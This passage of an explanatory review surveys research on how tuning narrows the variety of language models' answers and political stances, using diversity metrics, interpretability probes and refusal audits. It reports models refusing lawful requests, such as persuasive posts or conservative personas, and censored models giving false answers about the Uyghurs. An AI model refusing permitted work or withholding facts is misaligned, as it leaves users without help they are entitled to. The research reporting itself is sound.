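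- **RL-Zero** is a group of six models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The table gives the change in mean embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's value. Karouzos and colleagues tested contested topics using PRISM, a collection of people's conversations with language models. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
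|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, all tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, all tasks | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, all tasks | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |
| Think, PRISM | −75 | −3 | +1 | 22% |
| Instruct, PRISM | −65 | −11 | −1 | 22% |
| RL-Zero, PRISM | skipped | skipped | −5 | 95% |

After tuning, answers became much more alike in meaning. On average, the Vendi score fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for the finished Think and Instruct models. But the wording became more varied. On PRISM, a measure of how many different words and phrases the answers used rose from 0.24 to 0.74 for Think and 0.70 for Instruct.

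The sampling settings don't explain the gap. Karouzos and colleagues ran every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the base model's developers recommend 1.0 (lower temperatures make a model choose likely words more often). The base model's answers varied slightly more at 1.0, so running every model at 0.6 if anything understates the loss of variety.

Both finished models lost more variety on contested topics than on most tasks. On PRISM, each lost 78% of the base model's variety, and their Vendi scores fell from 4.6 to 1.6. The two models may still differ in how much their stances vary. Think's contradiction score was 1.04, close to the base model's 1.09, while Instruct's fell to 0.95. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that Instruct's answers converged in both wording and stance, while Think's still contradicted one another. They can't tell whether these contradictions reflect a real range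 of opinions or just incoherence.

The evidence for convergence in stance is weak. The two scores differ by only 0.09, and both are close to neutral. PRISM answers averaged more than 700 words, which is a lot of text to compare sentence by sentence. On WildBench, a set of user requests that Karouzos and colleagues also class as a test of value pluralism, Instruct scored 1.05, almost exactly the same as the base model. The fall in embedding distance on PRISM is much larger and much harder to dismiss, but it doesn't show which views disappeared.

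RL-Zero kept the base model's variety, as its 93% shows, largely because it remained a lot like the base model. Its answers improved less than those of Think and Instruct. When GPT-4.1 mini judged answers to PRISM prompts, it preferred Think to the base model 94% of the time, Instruct 91% of the time, and the RL-Zero models only 52% to 63% of the time. The RL-Zero models also solved about 50% to 61% of problems on a standard test of school maths, against 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

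### Data or method?

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the loss of variety more to the training data than to the training method. Think and Instruct went through the same three kinds of training, but nearly all of Think's loss happened during supervised fine-tuning, while Instruct had a second large loss during DPO. If the method alone determined the loss, both should have lost variety at the same stages.

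Their explanation is that two teacher models with related training write similar answers, and supervised fine-tuning copies that narrow range, leaving little for DPO to remove. Instruct started from the same narrowed model, but further training on a broader mixture restored a median of 40% of the lost variety, so DPO had more to remove.

They also checked whether reasoning before answering caused the narrowing. They inserted an empty reasoning block before the answer so that the Think models would skip their reasoning. On PRISM, the embedding distance barely moved, from 0.091 to 0.102. They report no recovery on any task, but in their own figures the distance for summaries of Reddit posts doubled to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also got much worse, so the added variety is hardly useful. For contested topics, at least, the narrowing doesn't depend on the reasoning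 format.

Evidence from other models gives some support to the data explanation. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on text from several models, rather than one, can limit the loss of variety in wording. Olmo 3, however, lost variety of meaning while its wording became more varied.

The case against the method is weaker than it first looks. Think and Instruct kept similar shares of their original variety, 38% and 34%. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that the data affected when and how sharply variety fell, but not its final level. People using the finished chatbot encounter only that final level. The researchers also compared existing models rather than training new ones on different data, and the two lines aren't independent because Instruct started from a Think checkpoint.

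The PRISM figures complicate the explanation further. On contested topics, Instruct had lost 65% of the base model's variety by the end of supervised fine-tuning, despite its broader data. It lost only another 11% during DPO, though that was about a third of what remained. One possible reason is that the broader data isn't very broad on these questions. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 all come from OpenAI, and if each answers political questions with a balanced survey, adding more of them won't add more positions.

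### Earlier comparisons

According to Karouzos and colleagues, Robert Kirk and colleagues reported in 2023 that RLHF made answers more alike, both for the same prompt and across different prompts. The second effect is easy to miss in a study that looks at one question at a time. For example, a model's essays on property and on prisons might each be reasonable but follow the same template and reach the same sort of conclusion.

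In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) approached the subject as psychologists, asking whether a model could stand in for a population of people who think differently from one another. They tested five pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. In most pairs, one model had instruction training and the other had preference training as well, so the comparison shows the effect of preference training more clearly than a comparison with a base model would.

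In one test, Murthy and colleagues asked 150 simulated people which colour they associated with each of 199 words, asking each person twice. If everyone in a population shares the same ideas, two answers from one person will differ about as much as answers from two people. Real people's answers differ more from other people's than from their own, and they score 15.82 on the measure the researchers built from this gap. No model scored close to that, and preference training lowered the models' scores by about 0.5 on average. The Gemma models were an exception at some temperature settings.

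The other test, which is closer to politics, used questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin, and similar questions about American politicians, including Lincoln, Sanders and Trump. A statistical model estimated the probability that the population held more than one concept of each animal or politician. Among real people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians, presumably because people disagree more about politicians. The language models generally showed no more variety for politicians than for animals. Preference training lowered the estimated probability by about 0.08.

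Murthy and colleagues speculate that developers' alignment efforts especially target political concepts because these attract more extreme and emotional language. But most of the models, including ones without preference training, showed no difference between politicians and animals, so something else probably explains it. Giving each simulated person an age, job and home town increased the models' variety less than adding unrelated or scrambled text to the prompt. This suggests that the increases had little to do with the reasons real people disagree.

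In *I've Seen How This Goes*, Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) break down the loss of diversity by training stage for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. They measure diversity without embeddings, by giving a separate base model ten answers, one after another, and testing how well it predicts the last one. If the answers are repetitive, the first nine make the tenth easy to predict. They multiply the tenth answer's remaining unpredictability by a measure of coherence, so that random text doesn't count as diverse.

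On 150 general prompts, the score fell from 0.481 for the base model to 0.329 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 in the final model. Supervised fine-tuning accounts for about three quarters of this drop. On 39 prompts chosen because they were open-ended, it accounts for slightly less than two thirds. This fits the Olmo 3 results for PRISM, where supervised fine-tuning also caused most of the drop. However, Khoriaty and colleagues sampled at most 100 tokens of each answer. Chat models often open with stock phrases, so the beginnings of their answers may be more alike than the rest.

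### Errors removed or views lost?

Like others, Lake and colleagues found that tuning was followed by a fall in the diversity of answers, in their case from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. On controversial questions, the average overlap in vocabulary between two answers rose from 0.17 in the base model to 0.36 in the chat model. But they attribute most of the apparent loss of diversity to quality control and to longer answers that combine several views.

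Their main evidence is that the content missing from the chat answers was mostly of low quality. They had GPT-4 rate how much of each base answer the chat answer already covered, and how helpful the base answer was. Some base answers didn't address the question, such as a block of computer code in response to an ordinary question.

They also showed that a base model can shift in the same direction without any training. When they placed three example questions and answers in the prompt, the vocabulary overlap rose to 0.23, the answers presented both sides more often, and repeated answers agreed more in stance. Part of the narrowing may therefore come from writing like a helpful assistant.

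This is a good argument about information, but it is less convincing about advocacy. A chat answer that includes the sentence "some critics argue that property entrenches inequality" covers much of the information in a page of abolitionist argument, but it doesn't argue for abolishing property. The page could still easily count as redundant in GPT-4's coverage ratings.

Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, reached a reassuring conclusion using a different method. They asked base and tuned versions of five models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, for arguments about everyday moral dilemmas and about public issues such as crime and automation. GPT-4o labelled each argument with the values it expressed, from a list of 301. Nair and Wang then grouped the arguments by value and compressed each group with gzip, a file-compression program. Repetitive text compresses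 more, so the compression ratio gives a rough measure of variety.

Tuning changed this measure very little, leaving variety about the same or slightly lower for most models. Nair and Wang conclude that tuning can preserve nuanced perspectives. But they pooled arguments from many questions, so a model that gave the same answer to a dilemma every time could still score well if its answers to other dilemmas were different. The prompt also asked for "different arguments". And gzip detects repeated wording, which did not increase in Olmo 3.

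Another result from the same study suggests the opposite. Nair and Wang asked each model to give the arguments in its own order of preference, and repeated each request ten times. Tuned models could still produce a range of arguments on request, but they ranked the values more consistently from one attempt to the next than they had before tuning. Nair and Wang also found that models used more varied arguments for the values they preferred. The arguments for less preferred values sometimes included counterarguments, which would be unusual in a sincere attempt to persuade.

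Karouzos and colleagues have the most useful evidence for settling the dispute, because they distinguished removing errors from narrowing the range of good answers. They chose six tasks on which a program can check whether an answer is correct, then measured the embedding distance among all 16 answers and among only the correct ones. If tuning only removes mistakes, the correct answers should vary as much after tuning as before.

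On a set of school maths problems, the distance fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the finished Think model. Among correct answers only, it fell from 0.135 to 0.050. Most of the loss therefore remained after the mistakes were gone. The share of the loss that was real narrowing differed a lot between tasks:

| Task | Share of lost variety that was real narrowing |
|---|---|
| Following checkable instructions | 83% |
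| Maths | 57–64% |
| Programming, basic exercises (MBPP) | 38% |
| Programming, writing functions (HumanEval) | under 10% |

So both sides of the dispute are right about some tasks. The base model's variety on HumanEval consisted almost entirely of broken programs, but on the instruction task, nearly all of the variety lost in tuning was among answers that met the requirements.

No program can mark an essay on private property as correct, so nobody has made the same calculation for political questions. The instruction task is probably the closest match. It includes requests for ordinary writing with a checkable condition, such as a minimum length, and very different texts can meet that condition. If the same is true of political essays, most of their lost variety is real. But a rambling or incoherent text can also meet a length requirement, so some of the 83% may still be worthless.

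A fairer test for political questions would remove the base model's incoherent and off-topic answers, then compare all the remaining positions with those of the tuned model. The stance counts from Lake and colleagues come close to this because they put off-topic answers and non-answers in a separate category. The shift from one-sided answers to "both" was therefore not due only to the removal of such answers.

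### Is safety tuning responsible?

None of these comparisons changes only the safety data, so none of them isolates the effect of safety tuning.

A general cause, such as imitation of a few teacher models, seems to account for most of the variety Olmo 3 lost in tuning. If safety data were the main cause, the models should have lost far more variety on contested topics than on tasks with no safety content. They did lose more than average on PRISM, but on a news summary task Think lost 80% and Instruct 82%, slightly more than either lost on PRISM. There is no obvious reason why harmlessness training would make news summaries so uniform. Safety tuning might still add to the loss on political topics.

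In the safety tests by Latif and colleagues, the RL-Zero version trained to follow precise instructions gave unsafe answers about a quarter as often as the base model. In the tests by Karouzos and colleagues, the same version kept 98% of the base model's variety on PRISM. This suggests that a model can become much less likely to give harmful help without its answers on contested topics becoming more alike. However, the evidence comes from one small model that was not trained specifically to be safe.

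The closest thing to a controlled experiment concerns cultural values rather than harm. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side of a disagreement while keeping everything else fixed. Each question describes an everyday decision between two reasonable options that differ on one of six dimensions, such as whether to put the individual or the group first. The researchers trained a separate copy of each model towards each end of each dimension.

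With supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the trained side on nearly every new question well before they had finished one pass through the training examples. The effect carried over to work and family questions, which Dierking and colleagues had left out of the training, and to answers in the models' own words, even though the training used only multiple choice. RLHF and DPO had similar effects.

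The models also became worse at taking the other side when told to. At first, they followed instructions to answer from either perspective, but with more training they increasingly picked the favoured option whichever perspective the prompt specified. Dierking and colleagues then asked the models to identify which option matched a given perspective. On most of the questions where the models had failed to follow the instruction, they could also no longer identify the right option. Refusal to comply explained only a small share of the failures. The models' ability to argue for the other side in free text lasted longer, but it declined too.

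This shows that training towards one value can weaken a model's grasp of the opposing one, so a narrow default answer may be harmful even if users can ask for something else. But Dierking and colleagues deliberately made the training completely one-sided, and they say the resulting models aren't meant to represent the ones people use. Safety data mostly concerns crime, abuse and dangerous instructions. It would weaken a model's grasp of a political view only if the model treated that view as similar to something harmful, or if the data consistently favoured the opposing view.

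Isolating the effect of safety tuning would require training a model with and without safety data, as Chehbouni and colleagues did with older models, and then comparing the two versions' repeated answers to contested questions. That experiment is missing, so the effect remains unknown.

### Larger models

The before-and-after comparisons above use models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Outsiders can test the commercial models only after tuning.

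The best-known evidence of this kind comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers fell into two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. They argued that each model repeats itself, that different models give similar answers, and that this threatens human creativity in the long term.

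Schaeffer and colleagues checked this against a larger set of responses shared by the original team. The river metaphor appeared in 90.2% of the answers, while weaving appeared in only 3.3% and was one of many rare metaphors. When they repeated the test on 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, the river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried.

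Some of the remaining variety came from answers that listed several metaphors instead of choosing one, as models often do with political questions. The model did this in 132 of the 750 answers. The effective number of metaphors was 6.2 with these answers included, but 1.9 among those that chose a single metaphor.

Schaeffer and colleagues also object to how Jiang and colleagues measured similarity in the original study. Jiang's team treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence and used pairs of answers to unrelated prompts, which have very little in common, as a baseline. But even among answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, 20% to 32% of pairs exceed 0.8. The same-prompt pairs in the original study exceeded it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after this correction. Neither team collected answers from people, who have also long compared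 time to a river. Without a human baseline or a base model, we can't tell from these results how much of the uniformity comes from tuning.

The two teams also disagree about the remedy. Jiang and colleagues concluded that developers need to change how they train models, partly because a sampling method meant to increase variety had made little difference. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased the variety of the answers. Their result also casts doubt on the claim by Karouzos and colleagues that diversity collapse cannot be addressed without retraining. The only alternative to retraining that Karouzos and colleagues tried was switching off the reasoning. Tuned models can still give at least some of the less common answers when users ask differently.

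## What tuning changes inside the model

A tuned model that never argues for abolishing private property may have lost the ability to make the argument (a loss of *capacity*), or it may still be able to make it but be less inclined to (a change of *disposition*). If only the disposition has changed, a user can get the argument by asking for it. Only more training can restore a lost capacity.

A model's answers often don't show whether it lacks the material or has it but doesn't express it, because a refusal looks the same in both cases. Some researchers therefore study the calculations inside the model.

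### Probes and autoencoders

As a language model reads, each of its layers turns the text so far into a long list of numbers called a *hidden state*. Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers, and each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers. A *linear probe* is a simple formula for reading one property off that list. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

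$$s=h\cdot w,$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ is the list of weights and $s$ is the score. Researchers choose the weights that best separate examples they have already labelled. Geometrically, the weights define a direction, and the score measures how far a hidden state lies along it.

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, fitted probes to the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B using 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress, labelled by party. A positive score means that a tweet looks Republican, and a negative score means that it looks Democratic. For pairs of tweets not used in the fitting, one from each party, the layer 18 probe scores the Republican tweet higher about 93.5% of the time.

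When Tam asked the model which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right only 64.4% of the time. The two percentages measure different things, but a gap remains when both are expressed as accuracy. If the scores for each party follow a bell curve, a simple cut-off would sort roughly 83% of the tweets correctly. The tuned model therefore contains more partisan information than its answers show.

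A probe finds only the property that researchers have labelled, but a *sparse autoencoder* can find recurring patterns without labels. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each hidden state by adding together a few directions, called *features*, from a large dictionary. Tam's autoencoder has 32,768 features and uses 64 at a time. Because so few are active at once, a feature often corresponds to something recognisable, such as a topic or a writing style. Someone still has to read the texts that activate it most strongly and decide what they have in common.

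### Llama 3.1 before and after tuning

In *The Neutral Mask* (2026), Tam used both tools to compare the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The test used 84 unfinished sentences about politics, history, science and everyday matters such as cooking a steak.

| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest probe score | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest probe score | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Mean | 0.101 | 0.169 |
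| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.07 |
| Different features active across the 84 prompts | 706 | 244 |

The text changed along with the scores. Given the opening "Medicare for All would", the base model wrote that the policy would "be a disaster for the American people", and then repeated itself. The tuned model started a new sentence and described a proposed reform that would give every citizen health coverage. The base model continued a sentence about abortion access with "a right, not a privilege", so it was not consistently conservative and seems to have taken whichever side the opening words suggested. The tuned model listed arguments or facts on every political prompt.

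Tam concludes that tuning leaves the partisan structure in place but stops it from shaping what the model writes. The evidence that the structure remains is strong, because the probe, which was built from the tuned model's hidden states, could not separate Republican from Democratic tweets so well if tuning had erased the difference in their language.

Some of the evidence that this structure no longer drives the text comes from the autoencoder. Tam read the 30 tweets that most strongly activated each of the top-ranked features and picked out five features with recognisable political content, including attacks on Biden and advocacy for progressive laws. Some of these were active in the base model on a few prompts, but all five were at zero in the tuned model on all 84 prompts.

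Tam also tested cause and effect by strengthening individual features in both models while they generated text. Strengthening the anti-Biden feature led the base model to write that federal diversity programmes were "a joke", and strengthening the progressive feature led it to write that they were a moral imperative. The tuned model described the programmes' aims in both cases, with only a slight change in framing.

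Tam also takes the fact that the intervention moved the probe score by the same amount in both models as a sign that the tuned model's internal representation still responds. This argument is weak because adding a fixed quantity to a hidden state always changes the score by a fixed amount, whatever the model does with it.

Tuning greatly weakened the causal link between partisan structure and output. *The Neutral Mask* describes the link as severed, which is too strong, since Tam's earlier study found that suppressed partisan output can be reactivated in the tuned model.

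### How much the scores can show

The narrowing of the scores is less certain than the change in the text. The base model's highest score, nearly five standard deviations above the mean, came from one prompt about a conservative think tank, "The Heritage Foundation promotes". Without that prompt, the base model's standard deviation would fall from 0.235 to about 0.20. That is still nearly three times the tuned model's figure, so the narrowing doesn't depend on a single outlier, but the drop in range from 1.753 to 0.399 exaggerates it.

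A more serious problem is that Tam fitted the probe only to the tuned model. The same direction may represent something else in the base model, and Tam warns against reading the base model's scores as left or right. Some of the wide spread in those scores could therefore reflect a poor fit between the probe and the model. Fitting a second probe to the base model would help, and would show whether tuning had made the two parties harder to tell apart. The study shows that the tuned model contains a good deal of partisan information, but not how much the base model contained.

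Even in the tuned model, the score doesn't always measure partisanship. The model's answers were balanced, but its average score of 0.169 is further to the Republican side than the average Republican tweet, at 0.080. Tam traces about two thirds of the 0.169 to a constant that the autoencoder learned from the tweets and adds to every prompt. A single feature, which responds to numbered points, cited statistics and formal language, accounts for most of the net contribution from individual features. Republicans wrote 18 of the 20 tweets that Tam counted for this feature, on subjects from border security to civil rights. The probe apparently learned to detect a style of formatting along with political content.

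This feature contributed the most on 83 of the 84 prompts. It suggests that the tuned model is preparing to write an orderly, informative answer whatever the subject, which looks more like an effect of training for helpfulness than of training against harm. Tam's comparison can't separate the two effects, because safety was only one aim of Llama 3.1's post-training, which combined supervised fine-tuning, selection of the best of several answers, and DPO over several rounds.

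The hand-read features also need to be interpreted with caution. One of the five, which Tam labelled as social justice advocacy, was also active in the base model on prompts about a healthy breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car. The dictionary has 32,768 features, so the tuned model may have had other active political features even though these five were inactive.

Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) found a smaller change when they tested the same pair of models with a different kind of question. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, they asked models whether they supported or opposed politicians' posts, with "neutral" and "not sure" as the other options. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B never chose "neutral", and the tuned version did so 11.4% of the time. Tuning also raised the share from 3.1% to 22.1% for a Gemma model from Google and from 5.1% to 16.2% for a Qwen model from the Chinese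 company Alibaba. All three models moved towards neutrality, but much less than Tam's balanced answers would suggest. Tam also points out that questionnaires that force a model to agree or disagree can bring out a lean that its open-ended answers don't show.

### When a refusal comes from missing concepts

A model might also refuse to argue for a view because it can write little about it. Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025) make this case in *Beyond the Surface* using *ideological depth*, which covers both how reliably a model follows political instructions without refusing and how many political features are active inside it.

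Kabir and colleagues compared the tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on 126 political statements. Each model answered as itself, as a liberal and as a conservative, and the prompt included either no argument, a liberal argument or a conservative argument. They counted refusals and missing answers as "null". Gemma took on either persona readily. Llama often refused to answer as a conservative, and its null rate reached 22% on LGBTQ+ rights and 16% on traditional values and gender roles.

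Gemma also had 7.3 times as many active autoencoder features as Llama on the average statement. Gemma had almost never refused, but when Kabir and colleagues set its 71 most important political features to zero, it refused far more often on most topics, frequently with generic safety language. They conclude that Llama's refusals come from a lack of political concepts rather than from sophisticated safety rules.

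The figure of 7.3 covers every feature active on a political statement, including any for grammar or style, though *Beyond the Surface* presents it as a count of political features. After selecting the features most relevant to the political contrast, Kabir and colleagues had 71 for Gemma and 16 for Llama. Even that comparison depends on two separately trained autoencoders, and the one for Llama was made for the base model. Tam found that the base and tuned versions of this Llama share only about 28% of their active features on a given prompt, so an autoencoder made for one may describe the other badly.

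The experiment on Gemma is better evidence because it involved changing the features and observing the result. It shows that damaging a model's political features can cause refusals, but not that this is why Llama refuses. Disabling many active features might push a model towards stock answers whatever those features represent. Disabling an equal number of non-political ones would test this. Kabir and colleagues acknowledge that some of the failures may reflect a more general loss of ability.

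Missing concepts also don't explain very well which questions Llama refuses. An automated judge could hardly ever identify healthcare as the topic from descriptions of Llama's features, yet Llama's null rate was only 1% on healthcare and zero on social welfare. Its refusals were concentrated on gender and sexuality, where developers have more reason to train for caution. The tuned Llama must also have some conservative concepts, since Tam's probe separates Republican from Democratic tweets in the same model.

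Recognising a conservative tweet is easier than defending a conservative position, though, so Llama could still lack the material it needs to defend one. The two explanations can also both apply. When Gemma lost its political features, it produced safety language it had learned in earlier training. A model missing the same features but without that training might have written a poor argument instead of refusing.

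### Withheld, lost or never learned

Research on how models store facts also suggests that tuning changes their behavior more than their knowledge. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared the base and tuned versions of several models, including Llama 3.1 8B. They had each model judge whether statements were true, using pairs such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They then copied parts of the hidden state from the true statement into the model's processing of the false one, to see which parts changed its answer.

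The important locations were almost the same before and after tuning, with correlations of 0.98 or higher for Llama across seven sets of statements. Hidden states copied from the base model nearly always worked in the tuned model, but copying in the other direction often failed. This suggests that tuning added new representations while keeping the old ones usable. The direction that separates true from false statements also stayed much the same, but the direction associated with refusing harmful requests changed. Facts about cities are much simpler than a case against private property, so this is only indirect evidence about political argument.

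Models can also retain political facts that they usually withhold. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports that Qwen3 usually gives false answers about the Uyghurs but occasionally gives true ones, which would be very unlikely if the information were gone. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of the Chinese model DeepSeek, found that the model's written reasoning and final answers differed most on politically sensitive prompts.

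Some models probably never acquired the capacity to express a wide range of views. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that larger models took on political personas better, most clearly in the Gemma family. Detailed persona descriptions helped the larger models reach more extreme economic positions, but small models responded to short and detailed descriptions in much the same way. If an 8-billion-parameter model writes a weak defence of theocracy, its size may be the reason, and in that case removing its safety training wouldn't help.

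Tuning can also destroy capacity, as Dierking and colleagues showed with deliberately one-sided training. But for mainstream partisan views, the evidence mostly suggests that ordinary post-training changes what a model tends to say rather than what it can say. The tuned Llama still contains the information but makes little use of it in its default answers.

This conclusion may not hold for radical positions. Tam's probe separates the two main American parties, and Kabir and colleagues compared liberals with conservatives, so neither study covers anarchism, monarchism or antinatalism. These views appear less often in ordinary political writing, and a model may have learned less about them before tuning. Researchers could fit separate probes to the base and tuned versions of a model, using anarchist and liberal essays instead of tweets, and compare how well each probe tells the essays apart.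 But a good score would show only that the model can recognise anarchist writing. Someone would have to read the model's own essays to judge whether it can make a case that an anarchist would endorse.

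## Audits of which political positions models will argue

The most direct way to find out whether a model will argue for a view is to ask it to. Auditors do this hundreds or thousands of times and count how often the model complies. They don't need the model's weights, so they can test the commercial systems that most people use. But they are testing a finished product, so they can't tell from a refusal alone what caused it.

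### How far models go across the political compass

The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire with 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents agree or disagree with each one, strongly or mildly. Their answers place them on two axes, an economic one from left to right and a social one from libertarian to authoritarian.

Researchers have mostly used the test to find a model's usual position. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025) used it in *POW* to measure how far a model can move from that position. They had 27 models write a short essay on every proposition, first with no role and then as eight extreme characters, such as an authoritarian of the economic left. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, rated how strongly each of the roughly 17,000 essays agreed with its proposition. Each character's essays gave one point on the compass, and the researchers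 measured the area the points covered. They call this area the model's Overton window, though the term usually means the range of views a society accepts.

The areas ranged from 0.3% of the compass for Claude 2.1 to 67.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model. Eight of the 27 models covered more than half. In most model families, the later versions covered much more than the earlier ones:

| Developer | Earlier model | Area | Later model | Area |
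|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 2.1 | 0.3% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.4% |
| Meta | Llama 2 | 1.7% | Llama 4 | 50.6% |
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 23.6% | GPT-5 mini | 62.5% |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Pro | 29.0% | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67.5% |
| Alibaba | Qwen 32B | 51.8% | Qwen 3 | 21.4% |

Area makes the differences look larger than they are, because it grows with the square of distance. A model that gets halfway to the edge in every direction covers a quarter of the compass. If the windows were all the same shape, Llama 2 would have reached about 13% of the way to the edge and Llama 4 about 71%, a fivefold increase in reach compared with a thirtyfold increase in area.

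Without an assigned role, GPT-4o was near the economic centre, at −0.4 on a scale where −10 is the far left. The later GPT-5 mini was at −6.2, yet it had a larger window, meaning it would argue a wider range of positions on request. A model's default answer can therefore become more one-sided while its window grows.

The models rarely reached authoritarian positions, whether left-wing or right-wing, or positions that were economically right-wing and socially liberal. Safety tuning could plausibly explain why authoritarian positions were rare. It is a much worse explanation for the other gap, because free markets and personal liberty are a standard combination in political philosophy and defending them is not obviously harmful.

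Azzopardi and Moshfeghi describe the models as "unwilling or unable" to argue for the missing positions, but their method can't distinguish unwillingness from inability. Their results suggest that ability matters a lot. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen covered 12.2% of the compass and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen covered 51.8%, and it would be surprising if Alibaba had trained the larger one to be so much less cautious. Size also complicates the comparison between generations, since the Llama 2 model had 7 billion parameters and the Llama 3.1 model had 70 billion.

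The same problem affects the finding that DeepSeek's models are among the most restrictive. The researchers ran open models on their own computers, so the "DeepSeek-R1" that covered 1.3% of the compass was probably a small model trained to imitate the full one, which has 671 billion parameters. Two of the four models listed under DeepSeek (DeepScaler and OpenThinker) came from other groups.

The ratings also add some uncertainty. The two researchers checked 248 essays by hand and agreed with GPT-3.5 Turbo 90.3% of the time on a two-way judgement, presumably whether an essay was for or against. But the window's area also depends on how strongly an essay agrees, so a model that argued for every position in a measured tone would get a small window. The researchers ran each prompt only once, almost always at the least random setting, and acknowledge that more sampling could have made the boundaries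 more precise.

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) note in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* that critics have accused the test of bias and of lacking a basis in theory, but consider many other tests used on language models worse. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test as a consistent basis for comparing many models. It cites evidence that models lean the same way on different political questionnaires, but concedes that the fixed answers can't fully capture a political view.

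A model could also give answers that span the whole compass and still refuse to argue for radical positions such as prison abolition or antinatalism. None of the 62 propositions is about either one, and a respondent reaches a corner of the compass by giving strong answers to many propositions, most of them quite ordinary.

### Listing arguments and writing posts

The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University that campaigns for free expression, tested requests closer to what people might type. For its report *That Violates My Policies*, Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) sent each of eight models 64 lawful but controversial prompts on subjects including reparations for slavery, transgender athletes in women's sport, and whether COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory. In 24 prompts, they asked for the arguments that supporters of a view would give, and in the other 40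 they asked for a Facebook post promoting one.

They counted an answer as a refusal if the model declined or contradicted the request, and as an acceptance if it did the task, even if it added counterarguments.

| Model | Arguments | Facebook posts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 100% | 93% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 (Mistral AI) | 100% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 100% | 85% |
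| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 100% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 100% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (DeepSeek) | 79% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 75% | 40% |

Every model from outside China answered all 24 requests for arguments. The two Chinese models refused some, always on topics that are sensitive in China.

These results separate unwillingness from inability better than the compass study does. Claude Sonnet 4 listed the arguments every time but refused to write 17 of the 40 Facebook posts. A post takes less skill than a list of arguments, and both tasks covered the same kinds of subjects, so the model was almost certainly unwilling to write the posts rather than unable to.

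It is less clear what the models were avoiding. A list of arguments attributes the view to other people, while a post is written in the user's voice. A post is also ready to publish, so developers worried about disinformation or fake accounts have a reason to treat it differently from a speech for a school debate. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues didn't test speeches or essays that take a side, so the gap could reflect caution about advocacy in general or only about social media.

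Company rules offer a partial explanation. Of the eight developers, only xAI had no rules against hate speech or disinformation, and its model accepted every request. But Meta and Mistral have both kinds of rule and their models still wrote 93% of the posts, so such rules evidently don't necessarily make a model refuse.

The differences between models look more precise in percentages than they are, because each post is worth 2.5 percentage points and the researchers sent each prompt only once. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 differ by four posts.

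They also chose subjects that people actively debate, which makes refusals harder to justify but leaves out most radical positions. An audit of this kind can show that a model will defend either side of a familiar controversy, but not how it responds when asked to argue for theocracy.

### What changed after February 2024

The same think tank had run a smaller test in February 2024. In *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt (2024) reported that six chatbots refused more than 40% of prompts. The chatbots would generally write for one side of an issue but not the other, though the evidence for this was anecdotal.

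Claude accepted none of the requests for posts in 2024 and 58% in 2025. Acceptance rose from 33% to 85% for Google's Gemini and from 56% to 68% for OpenAI's model. Gemini also answered all of the requests for arguments in 2025, up from 70% in 2024.

The 2024 and 2025 percentages aren't directly comparable because the 2024 set had just 28 prompts, 18 of them for posts, and the team added more in 2025. The earlier prompts asked for "soft" hate speech, the report's term for speech that is lawful but may hurt members of a community, while the later set also covered elections and wars. Some of the improvement could therefore come from easier prompts. Still, an increase from none of 18 posts to 23 of 40 is hard to attribute to chance, and it agrees with the compass results for Claude. Meta reported a similar change from its own tests, which Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues cite. Llama 3.3 refused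 7% of prompts on debated political and social topics, and Llama 4 refused fewer than 2%.

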